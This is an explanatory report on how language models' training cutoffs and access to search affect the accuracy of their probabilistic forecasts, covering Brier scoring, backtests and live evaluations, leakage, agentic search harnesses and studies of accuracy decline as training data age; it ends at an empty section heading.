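# How search access and training cutoffs affect the accuracy of AI forecasts

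## Training cutoffs, search and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing evidence rather than extending a statistical series. People forecast elections, wars, interest rates and product launches this way, often on public websites that score their forecasts. Since about 2020, researchers have put the same kind of question to language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text that produce text in reply to a prompt. A model can get information about an event from its training text, or from reports or a search tool supplied with the question.

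### The training cutoff

Developers first pretrain a model on a broad mass of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then fine-tune it on more selective data that shape how it behaves. The model's internal parameters normally stay fixed after release. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or no material. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7 and July 2025 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for the model of that name.

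A model's knowledge is already months old when the model is released to the public. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June. Its page for the next version, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September. After release, the knowledge users rely on keeps getting older until they move to a newer model.

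The stated date is only approximate. Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Haiku 4.5 this is February 2025, five months before its training data end. Fine-tuning may also add newer text, since it comes after pretraining, and Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that stated cutoffs usually reflect the pretraining data alone. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) mentions "substantial post-training" for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and says that the training data may include user feedback. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call stated cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee". They suggest leaving a margin of a few months or treating the model's release date as the limit.

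Several groups have tried to measure when models' knowledge actually ends. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that actually matches a model's knowledge of a given source, and found that it often differs drastically from the reported cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in the quality of the answers. They found two drops for Claude Sonnet 4, whose stated cutoff was January 2025. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The researchers suggest that separate phases of training may explain the two drops. Part of each drop comes from an increase in refusals, because developers often tune models to decline questions about recent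 events.

A model's apparent cutoff also depends on the subject of the questions. Meta's Llama 3.3 has a stated cutoff of December 2023, close to the likely cutoff of October 2023 that Pęzik and colleagues estimated using news questions. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter version on dated US economic facts, such as monthly inflation figures and month-end share prices, and found that its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. A plausible explanation is that the big news stories of 2022 and 2023 appeared in the training data often enough for the model to retain them, but the monthly figures did not. A forecast that starts from such a figure may rest on older knowledge than the stated cutoff suggests.

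### Search and the timeline of a forecast

Retrieval means supplying a model with outside text, such as news articles or web pages, when it makes a forecast. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early system. A model first writes search queries, some based on the question itself and some on sub-questions (for an election, these might cover campaign finance and the economy). The program sends the queries to news services, and a cheaper model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words. The program then summarises the best articles, gives the summaries to models that reason about the question, and combines several of their forecasts into one. A program that runs models through steps like these is called a forecasting harness. This one did its research in a single fixed round, whereas many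 later systems use agentic search, in which the model reads the results and then decides what to look up next.

To see what search can and cannot do, suppose a model's training data stop at the start of January 2026, roughly as Claude Opus 4.7's do. On 1 June, the forecast date, someone asks the model whether a central bank's interest rate will be lower on 1 September than on the forecast date. The question resolves, meaning its outcome is settled, on 1 September.

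Without search, the model has to answer using information that ends in early January. It lacks five months of inflation figures and bank decisions, and may even have the current rate wrong. A search on 1 June can supply all of that, but it can't show what will happen in June, July and August. The forecaster has to infer that from how often the bank has changed rates in the past, what its officials have announced and how the economy was heading in May. How much search helps therefore varies from question to question. It helps a great deal if the bank changed course in April, and much less if the outcome depends on a shock in July.

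A later model with more recent training data can also close the five-month gap. Claude Fable 5.1, with data up to June 2026, would have covered nearly all of it without search, but Anthropic released that model on the day the question resolved.

Search does not reliably correct stale knowledge, which is information from training that was true, or seemed true, before the cutoff but no longer is. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model with a search tool may fail to recognize that a question depends on the date, or may find only part of the information it needs. A model that treats its knowledge as current may not search at all. When they asked Llama 3.1 indirectly about a particular level of lead in factory workers' blood, it applied older, looser US standards without expressing doubt, although the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024.

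### The Brier score

Most studies score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability *f* that the forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so anyone can get 0.25 without knowing anything. Researchers average the scores over many questions.

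The squaring rewards honest probabilities. If an event's true chance is *p*, then a forecast of *f* scores on average

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. The first term is the uncertainty in the event itself, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it explains how a confident but uninformed forecaster can do worse than 0.25. Suppose that half the events in a set happen, and that a forecaster with no real information keeps answering 90%. The average score is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. To beat 0.25, someone who always puts 90% on the favoured side has to be right more than 70% of the time. For someone who puts 70% on it, being right more than 60% of the time is enough. A model with outdated knowledge runs the same risk if it gives a firm answer on a matter that has since changed.

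Early results support this. Halawi and colleagues gave 14 models questions from after their training cutoffs, without search, and most scored around 0.25 or worse. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 0.226 when it answered directly and 0.268 when prompted to reason in writing first. The best model, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208. The combined human forecast on the platforms that supplied the questions scored 0.149.

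The forecast date also affects scores. Halawi and colleagues simulated forecasts at up to five dates in the life of each question, and the crowd's score over the first three dates was 0.162. Later forecasts have less of the future left to predict, so scores from studies with different forecast dates are not directly comparable.

Brier scores also depend on which questions are asked. If only 30% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.21 without knowing anything about any particular event. To compare models that answered different questions, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the standing test ForecastBench, adjusts its Brier scores for difficulty. Its post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 0.117 and that a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. Differences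 of one or two hundredths are therefore worth taking seriously when the sample is large enough to establish them.

### Backtests and live evaluation

A live evaluation uses questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In a backtest, the researchers already know the outcomes and try to hide them from the forecaster. A live test of the interest-rate question takes three months to produce one score. In December, the same researchers could backtest the January-cutoff model in minutes by telling it the date is 1 June and limiting its search to pages published before then. They could change the prompt and rerun the test the same afternoon.

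That speed comes with a risk of leakage, which means that information from after the forecast date can reach the forecaster through its training or through a search that returns later pages. Live evaluation avoids leakage because the outcomes aren't known when the forecasts are made, but its results can arrive too late to be of much use. In the example, Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, between the forecast and the resolution. On ForecastBench, a new system waits 50 days for a place on the main leaderboard, and the original design includes questions that take ten years to resolve.

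The first large question sets were backtests. For *ForecastQA*, Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020) had online workers write 10,392 questions from 2019 news articles, and let models read only articles published before each question's date. The best model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly. Graduate students scored 71.2% when given ten retrieved articles per question, and 79.4% when they could search Google for earlier articles themselves. The students skipped 28.3% of the questions on average because they could not set aside what they already knew. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, introduced Autocast, which pairs 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments with a dated news archive. Their best model scored 65% on true-or-false questions, compared with 92% for the human crowd. This comparison is harsh because it uses the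 crowd's last forecast before each question closed.

Both sets were static, so the training cutoffs of newer models passed the dates of their questions. Jin and colleagues had to leave several recent models out of their main comparison because those models had trained on text from after January 2019. Zou and colleagues warned that pretraining on data from after mid-2021 would spoil their test in the same way. By early 2024 Halawi and colleagues needed newer questions, which they took from June 2023 onwards. Before the end of that year, Karger and colleagues reported that the latest models' cutoffs had passed those too. The benchmark *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes each model from questions that opened before its cutoff. According to Anthropic, the newest Claude models all have cutoffs of June 2026, so a question that resolved in the spring of 2026 can no longer test how well they forecast.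 The questions that remain for a new model cover only a short period, and Qian and colleagues caution that short periods may not separate skill from luck.

### Human yardsticks

Studies usually compare a model's score with the scores of people who answered the same or similar questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

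The forecasting platform Metaculus selects and pays a group of Pro forecasters, who compete against AI systems on live questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale, where zero means a tie. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Prediction markets and crowd forecasts are the easiest benchmarks to use. On markets such as Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Metaculus instead combines its users' forecasts into one. Both are hard to beat. Halawi and colleagues cite an analysis in which the whole Metaculus crowd did better than its 5, 10 or 30 best members. A study of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms found that collective forecasts generally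 matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*.

Human forecasters read the news, however, so comparing them with a model without search measures the effect of missing news as well as the model's judgement. A model with search may instead have an advantage over them, since it can find the crowd's forecast online and copy it.

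Halawi and colleagues' full system scored 0.179, against 0.208 for the best model without search, but the system also used fine-tuning and combined several forecasts, so the difference does not measure the effect of search alone. Controlled experiments isolate that effect by giving one model the same questions with and without search. Other studies track how accuracy changes as events move further from a model's cutoff. Backtests cover far more questions than either, and audits of them show how much information from after the forecast date gets in. Metaculus's tournaments and ForecastBench provide live results and records of individual errors. A smaller set of forecasts concerns the progress of AI itself.

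## Experiments that switch search on and off

Since 2024, several groups have given models the same questions with and without retrieved text. Search improved the average Brier score in nearly all of their experiments, but the gain ranged from about 0.01 to 0.26. This range is due partly to how each system searches, but more to the choice of questions and dates.

### One fixed round of retrieval

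Halawi and colleagues' system from 2024 shows how a fixed round works in detail:

1. The model writes queries from two prompts, one for the whole question and one for its sub-questions. The results overlapped little, so the researchers used both.
2. The program sends the queries to NewsCatcher and Google News, which the researchers chose from five services for the relevance of their results. It asks only for articles from between the opening of the question and the forecast date.
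3. GPT-3.5-Turbo rates the articles for relevance, and the program drops the low scorers. Showing the model only the start of each article cut the cost of this step by 70%.
4. The same model summarises the rest, and the 15 most relevant summaries go into the forecasting prompt.
5. The forecasting model restates the question, argues for and against the event, weighs the arguments and writes a first probability. It then checks whether that figure is too confident or too cautious, and considers how often similar events have happened.
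6. The program collects six forecasts, three from GPT-4 with different prompts and three from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. It combines them with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

The model writes all its queries before it reads anything, so the system can't follow up on what it finds. If an article mentions an unexpected court case, for example, the system can't look the case up.

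### Agentic search

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a loop that removes this limit. At each of up to ten steps, the model receives the question and everything it has found so far. It writes a summary of its current probability, the main evidence on each side and any open questions. Then it picks one action, such as running a web search, opening a page, fetching a data series or submitting a final forecast. With search available throughout, the written summary improved the forecasts of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash but not those of GPT-5.4.

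Runs on the same question can produce very different forecasts because different queries lead to different evidence. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs all started at 50%, and their forecasts diverged to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Many systems therefore average several runs. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs ten agents on each question. On 498 backtest questions from ForecastBench, averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.118 for a single forecast to 0.114.

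The Bridgewater system then adds a supervisor, another model that reads the ten lines of reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs new searches to settle them. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average only when it reports high confidence. Adding the supervisor brought the score to 0.1125, but a supervisor that could not search scored 0.117, worse than the plain average. The benefit may not carry over to other systems, since plain averaging did better than a similar supervisor in Murphy's preliminary runs.

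The system's last step, called Platt scaling, pushes the result away from 50%, because the researchers found that models hedge too much. It turns a probability *p* into *p*′ by the rule

log(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = √3 × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

so that 70% becomes 81% and 30% becomes 19%. Applied to the plain average, this step improved the score from 0.114 to 0.108. It helps only if the forecasts are mostly on the right side of 50% to begin with.

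Alur and colleagues also compared agentic search with three queries written in advance, on the same 498 questions. Agentic search scored 0.114 with one search service and 0.118 with another (lower is better). The prewritten queries scored 0.117 and 0.122 with the same services, and forecasting without search scored 0.123. Agentic search did better with both services, but by less than 0.004, and the choice of service made a slightly larger difference.

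*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference. GPT-5.5 answered 330 questions about events from January to March 2026, using a stored archive of news that stopped one day before each question resolved. The questions did not list possible answers, so the model had to come up with the right name itself. It got 31.2% right when it ran its own searches, about twice as many as when it received only the results of a single query made from the question's title. The type of question probably explains much of the contrast with Bridgewater's result, because a yes-or-no question already names the people and events to look up, while an open question may take several searches just to find the candidates.

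In *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did best against market prices when it made four to seven searches, and worse when it made 13 or more. Harder questions may have prompted more searches, so this doesn't show that the extra searches made the forecasts worse. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compares two ways of searching on 37 Polymarket events. GPT-5.4 needed far fewer searches and made a better starting estimate when it first sketched a quantitative model of the question and then looked up the information that model required.

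Forecasts made with agentic search can also rest on stale knowledge, because a model's old beliefs shape its queries. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to forecast with search and published the record of one run in *Do Your Own Research*. On a simulated date of 11 June 2026, they asked it whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The model searched for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign, found an article from August 2024, and listed as an open question whether his approach would change if he won that election. A filter against information from after the simulated date blocked the first two pages it tried to open. The model answered 20%. The question resolved as No, so the forecast received a good Brier score of 0.04, although its research was almost two years out of date.

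### What the experiments measured

Halawi and colleagues backtested their system on 914 questions that opened in or after June 2023. Without its fine-tuned model, the system scored 0.186 with retrieval and 0.206 without retrieval. Fine-tuning improved the score by a further 0.007, so retrieval accounts for most of the full system's lead over GPT-4 alone.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, guarded against leakage more carefully. They wrote 207 open-ended questions from articles that the Guardian published in July 2025, and gave the models only news from a stored archive, published at least a month before each question resolved. Five passages of a few hundred words each improved accuracy by 9 to 18% across models of several families and sizes, and adding more passages helped little. Since the models never saw the last month of news,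 these figures may understate how much search helps someone forecasting closer to the event.

The largest effect comes from Bridgewater's live test. Each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, Alur and colleagues drew 250 open questions from a prediction market and ran their system on them with and without search. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On these, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). With so few questions, the system's small lead over the market could be due to chance. For all 1,750 forecasts, the researchers measured the average squared difference from the market price. It was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without, or typical gaps of about 23 and 30 percentage points.

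Lee and colleagues backtested ten models on 150 markets from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The models made forecasts at five points in each market's life, and they could search the web with a date filter but could not see prices. The researchers report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so zero means a tie. Search raised every model's overall skill score, by between 0.14 and 0.59. But none of the ten beat the market overall, and search made the forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and forecast point.

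Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, provide the most recent figures. In September 2026 they ran searches every two days on open prediction-market questions and saved the results. Once the outcomes were known, they gave models the saved results, minus anything that showed the question's market price. This design allows repeated tests without leakage through search, because everything in the record was public before the outcome. It covers 144 questions:

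| Model | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.266 | 0.208 |

Without evidence, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 (lower is better). Evidence brought every model's score below 0.25, but none matched the market's 0.176. The sample is too small to be sure of each model's gain separately. Among the four models in the main comparison, only GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini had statistically significant gains. GPT-6.1 Sol was released after the questions had resolved, but its poor score without evidence does not suggest that it knew the outcomes.

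*ForeDreamer* reports that web evidence improved the average forecast across the models it tested on questions from Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) found no consistent gain from adding news extracts to 150 questions.

The next table compares the main experiments. Figures are Brier scores unless marked otherwise. Goel and colleagues' entry comes from a separate run in which GPT-5.5 revised its forecasts over three months, either with or without each day's new articles, and could search the older archive in both cases.

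| Study | Questions | Design | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 914, from June 2023 on | Backtest, fixed round | 0.206 | 0.186 |
| Alur and colleagues | 498, July 2024 | Backtest, agentic | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| Alur and colleagues | 64, August 2025 | Live, agentic | 0.361 | 0.100 |
| Karkar and Chopra | 150, January to July 2025 | Backtest, ten news extracts | 63–66% correct | 59–66% correct |
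| Chandak and colleagues | 207, July 2025 | Backtest, stored news, fixed round | – | Accuracy 9–18% higher |
| Lee and colleagues | 150, October 2025 to January 2026 | Backtest, agentic | – | Skill score 0.14–0.59 higher |
| Goel and colleagues | 330, January to March 2026 | Backtest, stored news, agentic | 17.9% correct (no new articles) | 24.8% correct (new articles daily) |
| Tao and colleagues | 144, September 2026 | Replay of searches recorded live | 0.258–0.300 | 0.208–0.244 |

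### Why the gains differ so much

Search improved the score of Bridgewater's system by 0.009 in the backtest and by 0.261 in the live test. The scores with search were similar, at 0.114 and 0.100, so nearly all of the difference between the two gains comes from how badly the system did without search in the live test.

One likely reason is the age of the model's knowledge. The system ran on OpenAI's o3, whose training cutoff Alur and colleagues give as October 2023 in one place and May 2024 in another. The backtest questions date from July 2024, two to nine months after the cutoff. By the live test in August 2025, the gap was at least 14 months.

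An overconfident model that lacks the relevant knowledge then scores very badly, and Platt scaling may have made the score worse. The researchers removed it for the backtest comparison but do not mention removing it for the live one. If a model knows nothing useful about a set of events, half of which happen, forecasts of 70% score 0.29 on average. After scaling to 81%, they score about 0.35. The 0.361 therefore comes from a system that was built to use search and then run without it. A model set up to forecast without search would probably have been more cautious and scored better.

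The time left before resolution also matters. In Lee and colleagues' test, search raised the skill score by an average of 0.06 just after a market opened and by 1.18 just before it closed. By then there is more news to find, and it bears more directly on the outcome. However, the skill score exaggerates the trend because it divides by the market's own Brier score. If the market's score has fallen to 0.05, an improvement of 0.05 in the model's Brier score raises its skill score by a full point. Tao and colleagues saw no such trend in ordinary Brier scores. Their models did better with evidence than without it at every stage, but the scores stayed roughly flat as the event approached. Their questions ran for two weeks at most, compared with a median of 89 days for Lee and colleagues' markets, so both findings may be right.

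The effect of search also varies by subject. Search helped all ten of Lee and colleagues' models on sports and on economic statistics, but it hurt six of them on science and technology and seven on politics. On politics, GPT-5.2 almost tied with the market without search, at −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with it. Karkar and Chopra's results by category are partly similar. Averaged over their four models, news raised accuracy from 47% to 59% in finance and from 52% to 59% in sports, but lowered it from 68% to 58% in technology and from 63% to 49% in entertainment. A search about an economic release or a match usually turns up relevant recent figures, while coverage of technology and entertainment contains more rumour and promotion. The samples are small, with 30 markets per category in the first study and 25 questions in the second.

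Leakage can inflate the gain from search in any backtest that searches the live web. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the outcomes were known, with date filters on, Gemini's forecasts were far more accurate than with the original search results. Lee and colleagues relied on such a filter, so some of their late gains may come from articles that appeared after the forecast date. Leakage cannot explain the gains in Bridgewater's live test or in ForecastGym, which used only what a search returned while the questions were still open.

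A search can also find the market price, in which case the score measures the judgement of traders. Afifi and colleagues found that removing access to the price worsened the Brier scores of four leading models by 0.055 to 0.075, more than most of the gains from search in the table. In Bridgewater's live test, the prompt contained no prices, and the researchers blocked the websites of the most popular prediction markets. A news story that quoted the odds could still have got through. But on the 1,750 open markets, the forecasts typically differed from the price by 23 points, so the system was not copying it.

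When models can't see market prices, search may help little on questions that are still in doubt. Afifi and colleagues tested models on 265 Polymarket questions with prices between 10% and 90%, one week to three months before resolution. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with up to three searches per question, no better than a constant 50%, while the market scored 0.189. Their strict filter against later information may have also removed useful pages.

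### How added news makes forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra examined cases where news turned a right answer into a wrong one. They gave each model every question twice, first alone and then with up to ten news extracts from before the question was created. With the news, GPT-5's accuracy over all 150 questions rose from 63% to 66%, while accuracy fell by two to four points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Each change amounts to three to six questions, so the totals show only that the news brought no large benefit.

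The study's Brier scores are harder to trust. Without news, GPT-4.1 has an accuracy of 88% on geopolitics and a Brier score of 0.40, but a model with that accuracy could not score worse than 0.34 if its probabilities agreed with its answers. GPT-4.1 may have reported its confidence in its answer, whether Yes or No, instead of the probability of Yes that the scoring required.

Karkar and Chopra call one kind of error recency bias, in which a model gives the latest headlines too much weight relative to the longer record. They asked whether the S&P 500, an index of US shares, would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. Without news, a model answered No, reasoning that the index was struggling to pass 6,000 and that only a few trading days remained. When given news of record highs and of analysts' targets of 6,100, it switched to Yes and was wrong.

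Models given news can also treat rumour as fact. One model was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, it answered No with 85% confidence, citing precedent and how slowly policy changes. After reading headlines that such a rise was "likely", it answered Yes with 65% confidence. The tariffs did not reach that level in time.

Search results can also make a model misread a question, an error Karkar and Chopra call definition drift. They asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, a model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications that month, and correctly answered Yes. When the prompt included search results about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, the model answered about the trucking show instead and got the question wrong.

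Newer models make similar mistakes. In Tao and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 found undated pages about a team's win in 2018 and mistook them for news of the coming match. It was also too sure that events would not happen, and 38% of those it gave a probability near 5% did happen. A system that keeps notes between searches can preserve such errors. Before the Norwegian central bank's decision in September 2026, all four models in the main comparison stressed softer inflation in their notes, and the probability they gave to a rate rise gradually fell. The market moved the other way, and the bank raised its rate. Goel and colleagues saw the same problem in FutureSim, where models came to treat their own earlier notes as established fact.

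Still, the models seem to lose more accuracy by missing evidence than by misreading it. Tao and colleagues had a model that knew the outcomes judge what went wrong in 111 cases where the forecasting models trailed the market by more than 0.1. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecasters had missed as to information they had seen and misjudged. In one misjudged case, the question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, and the models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three of them put the chance at 43% to 60%, while the market put it at 6%. In a case where the decisive information was missing, every search service returned first-week sales projections of 46,000 or less for a new album, but the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000.

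## How accuracy changes as a model's training data age

Without search, Bridgewater's system did much worse when its model's knowledge was over a year old than when it was a few months old, but the two tests also differed in their questions and settings. Isolating the effect of age requires similar questions spread over several years. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) built such a set, Daily Oracle, from the daily news. The eight models they tested are old now, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the pattern of decline still matters to anyone who relies on a model months after its release.

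### The Daily Oracle study

For each day, the researchers' program picks six articles from five US news outlets, three at random and three from the most heavily covered stories. OpenAI models summarise what is new in each article and write two true-or-false and two multiple-choice questions about it. They add three wrong options to each multiple-choice question, then score every question on seven criteria, such as whether anyone could have known the answer before the article appeared. Each true-or-false pair is meant to have one yes and one no answer, so guessing gets about 50% right on those questions and 25% on multiple choice. One question is where the second known US case of bird flu in a human will be reported by March 2024 (the answer is Texas).

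The study used 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from January 2020 to December 2024. Four people checked a sample of 60, and the program's decisions to accept or reject questions matched their consensus 85% of the time. But the four hardly agreed on whether a question had been unanswerable before its article came out, so some questions may not require forecasting.

The models first answered without any articles. From the start of the period to the end, their average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true-or-false questions and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions. These are drops of 13.9 and 6.6 percentage points, which Dai and colleagues report as relative declines of 21.55% and 11.33%.

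| Model | Stated cutoff | True/false, 2020 | True/false, 2024 | Multiple choice, 2020 | Multiple choice, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 76.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 69.7% | 56.9% | 70.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 62.9% | 56.1% | 50.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 65.1% | 57.0% | 52.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 58.7% | 55.8% | 47.9% | 43.3% |
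| Qwen 2 7B | Unknown | 62.4% | 53.0% | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Unknown | 57.8% | 36.0% | 57.4% | 46.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Unknown | 57.6% | 40.9% | 50.1% | 43.0% |

Based on the yearly averages in the table, accuracy fell 11.9 points on true-or-false questions and 9.4 on multiple choice, a smaller gap than the headline figures suggest. Refusals also enlarge the true-or-false decline. Mixtral and Mistral refused to answer roughly 10–30% of those questions, and Dai and colleagues counted each refusal as an error, which put both models below 50%. The other six models lost an average of 9.5 points on the same questions. Accuracy still declined when the researchers left the refusals out.

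In a second test, the models could use a limited news archive. A keyword search selected the five most relevant articles published before the day each question resolved, and the prompt included up to 512 words from each article. The researchers also ended the archive at various earlier dates, such as September 2021 and March 2024, to test the effect of having only old news. Mixtral was more accurate with archives that ended later, and its accuracy dropped just after each end date. Llama 3 did better with an archive that ran past its training cutoff, but could do worse than with no articles when the archive ended before the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with articles than without, probably because its training data already covered many of the events and the keyword search returned irrelevant text. Recent articles generally raised accuracy, but accuracy still declined over time with every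 archive.

When the researchers supplied the article behind each question, accuracy came close to 90%, but most models still did somewhat worse on later articles. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations were out of date, which made newer text harder for them to use. Another possibility is that a model can draw on both the article and its memory for an event from 2020, but may have only the article for an event from 2024.

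Some of the decline may come from the questions. All the models began to lose accuracy faster around September 2021, whatever their own cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suggest that training collections contain more text from before that date, or that websites later blocked the programs that collect it. Harder questions after that date would produce the same curves. The researchers also tried 12,438 questions from forecasting platforms, and 3,232 better ones selected from the same source, and found no clear trend in either set. They attribute this to uneven question quality and sparse coverage of the early years, which is plausible, but the smooth decline still appears only with one kind of machine-written question.

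### Remembered outcomes and outdated background

The Daily Oracle curves mix two effects. Before its cutoff, a model may have read how an event turned out. After the cutoff it has to forecast, using background knowledge that gets older every month. If *r* is the share of outcomes the model remembers and *g* is its accuracy on the rest, then

accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *g*

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 81% of the true-or-false questions from 2020 correctly. If it would have got 60% right without remembering any outcomes (*g* = 0.60), then the share of outcomes it remembered, *r*, is (0.81 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about half. For questions about events after the training cutoff, *r* is close to zero, so accuracy is close to *g*.

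A sharp drop in accuracy at the cutoff therefore reflects the loss of remembered answers, not a sudden decline in forecasting ability. A gradual decline after the cutoff is a fall in *g*, and this is the part that affects people who use a model for live questions. Accuracy can also decline gradually before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years and a model has read less about recent ones.

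But *g* can fall for two reasons: the model's background knowledge goes out of date, and the events lie further beyond the last thing it knows. Chandak and colleagues saw accuracy fall gradually from month to month on their own test set, and they hypothesized that events further in the future are harder to predict. Without search, we can't separate the two explanations, because both grow with the time since the cutoff. Searching an archive that runs up to the day before resolution removes most of the second. Accuracy in Daily Oracle still declined with such an archive, which is some evidence that outdated background knowledge matters on its own, although harder questions could also explain the decline.

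Daily Oracle's curves average five months at a time, which makes a sharp drop hard to find. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4.2% a year before its cutoff and 18.5% a year after it, but its true-or-false accuracy fell faster before the cutoff than after. Uncertainty about the cutoffs also makes the results harder to interpret. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pęzik and colleagues found breaks in September 2023 and March 2024, while the stated cutoff is April 2024.

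*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the drop much more clearly, using resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 around January 2025. Because the jumps came at different dates, a change in the questions can't easily explain both. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek did better than GPT-5.1 (0.136 against 0.204), but GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions from after both cutoffs. Human forecasters found the older and newer questions about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243. The researchers told the models to ignore everything after 2022, so the jumps probably understate how much the models remembered.

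Remembered outcomes can also distort comparisons between models. When *WorldReasoner* dropped questions that began before each model's cutoff, accuracy without search fell by 7.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 10.6 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Accuracy fell by less than two points for a Gemini model with an earlier cutoff, because only 12 of its 120 questions were dropped.

Accuracy seems to fall more slowly after the cutoff. Dai and colleagues' fitted line for Llama 3's multiple-choice accuracy was falling by about 0.06 points a month at the cutoff and 0.13 by the end of 2023, and even the later rate is under two points a year. Good search may further reduce the accuracy lost as training data ages, since OpenAI's o3 scores slightly above the much newer GPT-5.5 High on Metaculus's live leaderboard.

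### Stale knowledge in individual forecasts

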